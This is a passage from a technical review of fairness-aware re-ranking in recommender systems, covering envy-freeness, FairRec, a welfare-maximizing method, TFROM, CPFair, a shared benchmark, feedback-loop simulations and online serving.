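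In their last case, each user gets two items in the colour they like and three in the other colour. Everyone has the same utility, so standard fairness measures give a perfect score, but every blue user would prefer the red user's list and the red user would prefer any blue user's. Aird and colleagues conclude that lists can be fair despite widespread envy, or unfair without any envy, and that neither envy-freeness nor EF1 is in general a suitable measure.

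The last case doesn't violate EF1, because the other list contains three items the user likes, and removing one would make it worth exactly as much as the user's own. Still, it isn't clear that these lists are fair. A recommendation can usually go to any number of people, so the platform could give each blue user the red user's list and make them all better off.

Nobody seems to have replied directly to Aird and colleagues, but Do and colleagues had already defended envy-freeness in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (2021). They argue that it is unfair to deny a user a better list that the system already gives to someone else. Unlike a rule that everyone must get the same items, envy-freeness respects people's tastes by letting lists differ as long as each user prefers their own. The first example shows that envy-freeness isn't sufficient,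 but this does little to weaken their position because they proposed it as a complement to other tests.

The objection is stronger against FairRec, where EF1 is the only protection for users. Suppose a user loves silent films and re-ranking removes them all from their list. If nobody else's list contains silent films, the user has nothing to envy, so EF1 holds however much they have lost, although the loss would show in the satisfaction ratio.

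Envy is more informative when people compete for something scarce, such as attention on a dating site, where recommending one person more often leaves less for others. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) applies envy-freeness to people's opportunities to be recommended. There is always a policy that avoids this envy on both sides of the market, but it may not produce the most matches, and maximizing total welfare may create envy.

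### The welfare method

Do and colleagues take a different approach from FairRec. Their method has no minimum for any item or user, and instead looks for the lists that maximize a single function:

W = (1 − λ) × (sum of ψ(u, α₁) over users' utilities u) + λ × (sum of ψ(e, α₂) over items' exposures e)

A user's utility is the sum of the predicted scores in their list, with more weight on the higher slots. The function ψ makes each extra unit count for less as the total grows:

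- ψ(x, α) = x^α if α is above 0
- ψ(x, α) = log x if α is 0
- ψ(x, α) = −x^α if α is below 0

λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much items matter compared with users. α₁ controls how strongly the method favours the worst-off users, and α₂ controls how strongly it favours the least-shown items. (One sentence in the paper swaps α₁ and α₂, but the formula is clear.) The table shows how much more a small gain counts for a user with a utility of 10 than for a user with a utility of 20.

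| α₁ | Weight of a gain for the worse-off user, relative to the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 2 |
| −2 | 8 |

At α₁ = 1, only the users' total matters. As α₁ falls without limit, the method approaches the rule of helping the worst-off user first, then the second worst-off, and so on.

Do and colleagues prove that if λ is strictly between 0 and 1 and both α₁ and α₂ are below 1, the lists that maximize W are fair in the sense given by the generalized Lorenz curve. If another set of lists had a better curve for users and a curve at least as good for items, the users' part of W would be higher, because every gain counts and gains to worse-off users count more. The items' part would be no lower, so W would be higher overall, which is impossible because the original lists already maximize it. Any further help for the worst-off users must therefore harm items, reduce users' total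 utility or leave a larger group of poorly served users worse off.

The guarantee rules out levelling down that benefits no one, but only in terms of predicted utilities. How close the lists come to the best true welfare therefore depends on how accurate the predictions are.

### How the method places a rare item

The function depends on everyone's lists at once, since an item's exposure adds up over all users. Do and colleagues maximize it with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which breaks the problem into many easy sorting tasks. When α₁ and α₂ are both 0, it works like this:

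1. Start from the ordinary rankings and calculate each user's utility and each item's exposure.
2. Give each item an adjusted score for each user: (1 − λ) × (predicted score) / (the user's utility) + λ / (the item's exposure).
3. Sort each user's items by adjusted score.
4. Mix the new rankings with the old ones as probabilities, giving the new ones less weight in each round, and repeat.

For example, suppose λ is 0.1 and a hit with an exposure of 100 competes with a rare film with an exposure of 2. Two users both score the hit at 5 and the rare film at 4. The rare film's advantage from exposure is 0.1 × (1/2 − 1/100) = 0.049. For a user whose utility is 20, the hit's advantage from its higher score is 0.9 × 1/20 = 0.045, so the rare film ranks higher. For a user whose utility is 10, that advantage is 0.09, so the hit stays ahead, and the rare film goes only to the user who already has the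 higher utility.

When α₁ is 0, doubling all of a user's scores doesn't change how much protection they get, because dividing by utility cancels the doubling. When α₁ is positive, the preferences of users with high scores count for more, and when it is negative, they count for less.

The method protects users with poor lists, but it does not limit each user's loss and offers no guarantee to users who were already well served. A user whose utility falls from 24 to 20 is still better off than one who had 18 all along, so the method may let the first user bear most of the loss.

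It also evens out exposure more directly than it raises aggregate diversity. As an item's exposure approaches zero, an extra showing adds more and more value, so in theory every item gets some chance of appearing. In practice, Do and colleagues add a small constant that limits this effect. The system also has to draw lists from the probabilities. As with the research papers, drawing each list separately could leave out more than a third of the items with one expected appearance each, or about 5% of those with three.

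### Results for the worst-off listeners

Do and colleagues tested the method using the listening histories of about 1,900 Last.fm users and the 2,500 most-played items. They treated the predicted preferences as true, so the test compares the ranking methods, not the quality of the predictions. They tried α₁ at 1, 0 and −2 and kept α₂ at 0.

Lower values of α₁ made users' utilities more equal but reduced their total, at various levels of inequality between items. With α₁ at 0, the worst-off 10% and 25% of users did about as well as under FairRec, while total utility was higher. The extra utility went to better-off users, so the Gini coefficient for users' utilities was slightly higher than under FairRec.

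When the platform accepted very unequal exposure, all the methods gave users about the same total utility. When the items' Gini coefficient was 0.5 or lower, the welfare method gave users more utility than FairRec and two methods that penalize unequal exposure. But when Do and colleagues measured inequality between items by the standard deviation instead of the Gini coefficient, the method that directly penalizes the standard deviation did best. Tests on a larger Last.fm data set and on MovieLens 20M gave similar results.

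Strongly protecting the worst-off users can greatly reduce total utility. In the Twitter experiment, where users are also the items, lowering one setting, α, from 1 to −5 raised the combined utility of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280, but total utility fell from about 17,000 to 6,400. That is a loss of about 66 points overall for each point the worst-off tenth gained. Recommending people to each other is harder than recommending music, but the example shows why a platform should look at the whole trade-off curve before choosing a setting.

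### TFROM and CPFair

*TFROM* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to sharing losses equally between individual users. It measures each user's list by its nDCG relative to the original list, so every user starts at 1, and aims to give all users the same value after re-ranking. Unlike the satisfaction ratio, nDCG takes account of an item's position. If five items all score 5 and an item scoring 4 replaces one of them, the satisfaction ratio falls by 4% wherever the replacement is. nDCG falls by 6.8% if the replacement is in the top slot, but by only 2.6% if it is in the fifth.

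For providers, TFROM allocates exposure in proportion to either the number of items they offer or their items' total predicted scores. This does not necessarily raise aggregate diversity, because a studio with ten films can get its full share of exposure from one film that appears often, even if the other nine are never recommended.

Wu and colleagues state as a theorem that when exposure becomes fairer to providers, fairness between customers falls or stays the same. This is true of the first step away from the original lists, where every customer has the maximum score, but not of every later step. For example, if re-ranking has lowered one customer's score, giving all the others a new film at the same relative loss can make exposure more even and make the customers equal again.

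The method uses heuristics because the exact problem is too hard to solve at scale. Wu and colleagues report that, in tests on three data sets, it was fairer to both sides than the methods they compared it with and kept the lists closer to users' preferences. The lists still lost some quality, because any change from the original lists lowers quality by this measure.

In *CPFair*, Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo (2022) compare groups instead of individuals. Their re-ranker adds two penalties to the usual goal of high predicted scores, one for the gap in recommendation quality between active and less active users, and one for the gap in exposure between popular and long-tail items. They tested it with four recommendation models on eight data sets and averaged the results.

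| Version | Average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original lists | 0.2832 | – |
| Item groups only | 0.2756 | −2.7% |
| User and item groups together | 0.2868 | +1.3% |

On average, re-ranking for fairness to both users and items did not reduce accuracy. Re-ranking for item fairness alone had a less clear effect on users. Naghiaei and colleagues write that it worsened the gap between user groups, but by their own definition their figures show a slight improvement, from 0.3280 to 0.3234.

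CPFair evens out exposure between two groups of items but has no coverage target, so a few long-tail items could fill all the slots their group gains. Individual users can also lose a lot even when the gap between user groups is small. *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization* (2024) describes a similar method, CP-FairRank, which improved a combined measure of fairness to consumers and producers in every experiment. CP-FairRank also works with groups, so it has the same limitations.

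### A common benchmark

Different data and measures make these results hard to compare. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *FairDiverse*, built an open-source toolkit that runs many such methods under the same conditions. They re-ranked lists of games from the online store Steam and measured fairness between game categories. These are the results for lists of ten:

| Method | List quality relative to the original | Utility loss | Gini coefficient between categories |
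|---|---|---|---|
| CPFair | 0.998 | 0.004 | 0.442 |
| FairRec | 0.953 | 0.109 | 0.510 |
| FairRecPlus | 0.977 | 0.054 | 0.525 |
| Welfare method | 0.967 | 0.058 | 0.264 |

The welfare method spread exposure across categories far more evenly than FairRec and caused users about half as much loss. FairRecPlus also halved FairRec's loss to users, a much bigger improvement over FairRec than it made in the Google test.

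The table is a poor basis for choosing between the methods, and Xu and colleagues say that ranking them was not their aim. All the methods ran with default settings, and a different α or λ could change their order. FairRec gives guarantees to individual items, so a measure of evenness between categories doesn't test what FairRec is designed to do. The toolkit's description of the welfare method mentions only the worst-off items, so the toolkit's version may leave out the special weight for worst-off users. The benchmark also doesn't report coverage of individual games or inequality between users.

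### Whether the effects last

*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulates the feedback loop between recommendations and training data over about 50 rounds. In each round, the system retrains its model and gives every user 30 recommendations. Each user then picks one at random and rates it, usually close to 4 out of 5.

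The simulation covered two re-ranking methods: xQuAD, which mixes long-tail items into the lists, and a form of calibrated popularity. On MovieLens 1M, both kept reducing popularity bias throughout the simulation, but the effect was noticeable only when re-ranking strength was set high (0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). On Epinions, a sparser set of product ratings, the effect was sometimes small even at those settings. Without re-ranking, several of the recommendation models covered less of the catalogue over time.

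The simulation favors re-ranking because its users are as likely to choose an obscure item as a popular one, and they nearly always like it. Real users might ignore the obscure items, and the model would then learn to rank them lower. The simulated ratings also came to dominate the sparse data. With one new rating per user per round, 50 rounds add about 424,000 ratings to Epinions, which started with 300,000.

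Holzleitner and colleagues measured effects on items and average accuracy, and did not test FairRec, the welfare method, TFROM or CPFair, so it is unknown whether the same users would bear the losses round after round. Feedback could reduce or increase those users' losses. A user who receives many unfamiliar items gives the system more varied data, which might improve later lists, or might make the user look more tolerant of such items and lead the system to recommend even more of them.

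### Serving one user at a time

FairRec and the welfare method compute all users' lists together, which suits a weekly email to every customer. On a website, users arrive one at a time, and the system has to respond to each within moments without knowing who will come next. If a plan gives each missing item to exactly one user, that item goes unseen when the user doesn't visit. If a tenth of users visit on a given day and the missing items are spread evenly across users, about nine in ten of those items go unseen that day.

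Biswas and colleagues suggest running FairRec on the users who are active at a given moment, but leave a fully online version to later work. TFROM already has one, which builds a list whenever a customer makes a request.

There seems to have been little recent progress on limiting each user's loss, and no online method from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so. Data Skeptic's *Social Choice for Fair Recommendations*, an interview with Robin Burke, covers a dynamic framework that balances several fairness goals while keeping lists personalized. The FairDiverse toolkit handles only single rounds of recommendation.

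When coverage is the only goal, a simple online rule works reasonably well. Suppose each visitor can give up at most q slots over a week. When someone arrives, the system gives them any missing items that suit them until they reach the limit. This places at least half as many missing items as the best possible plan with the same limit, even if that plan could foresee every visit. If the best plan gives a visitor an item that the rule never places, the item was available when that visitor came, so the rule must have given them q other missing items. The best plan gives each visitor at most q missing items, so the items it places and the rule misses can't outnumber the ones the rule places.

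Without the limit, the users who arrive first could also bear most of the loss. For example, Monday morning's visitors could receive most of the week's unfamiliar items.
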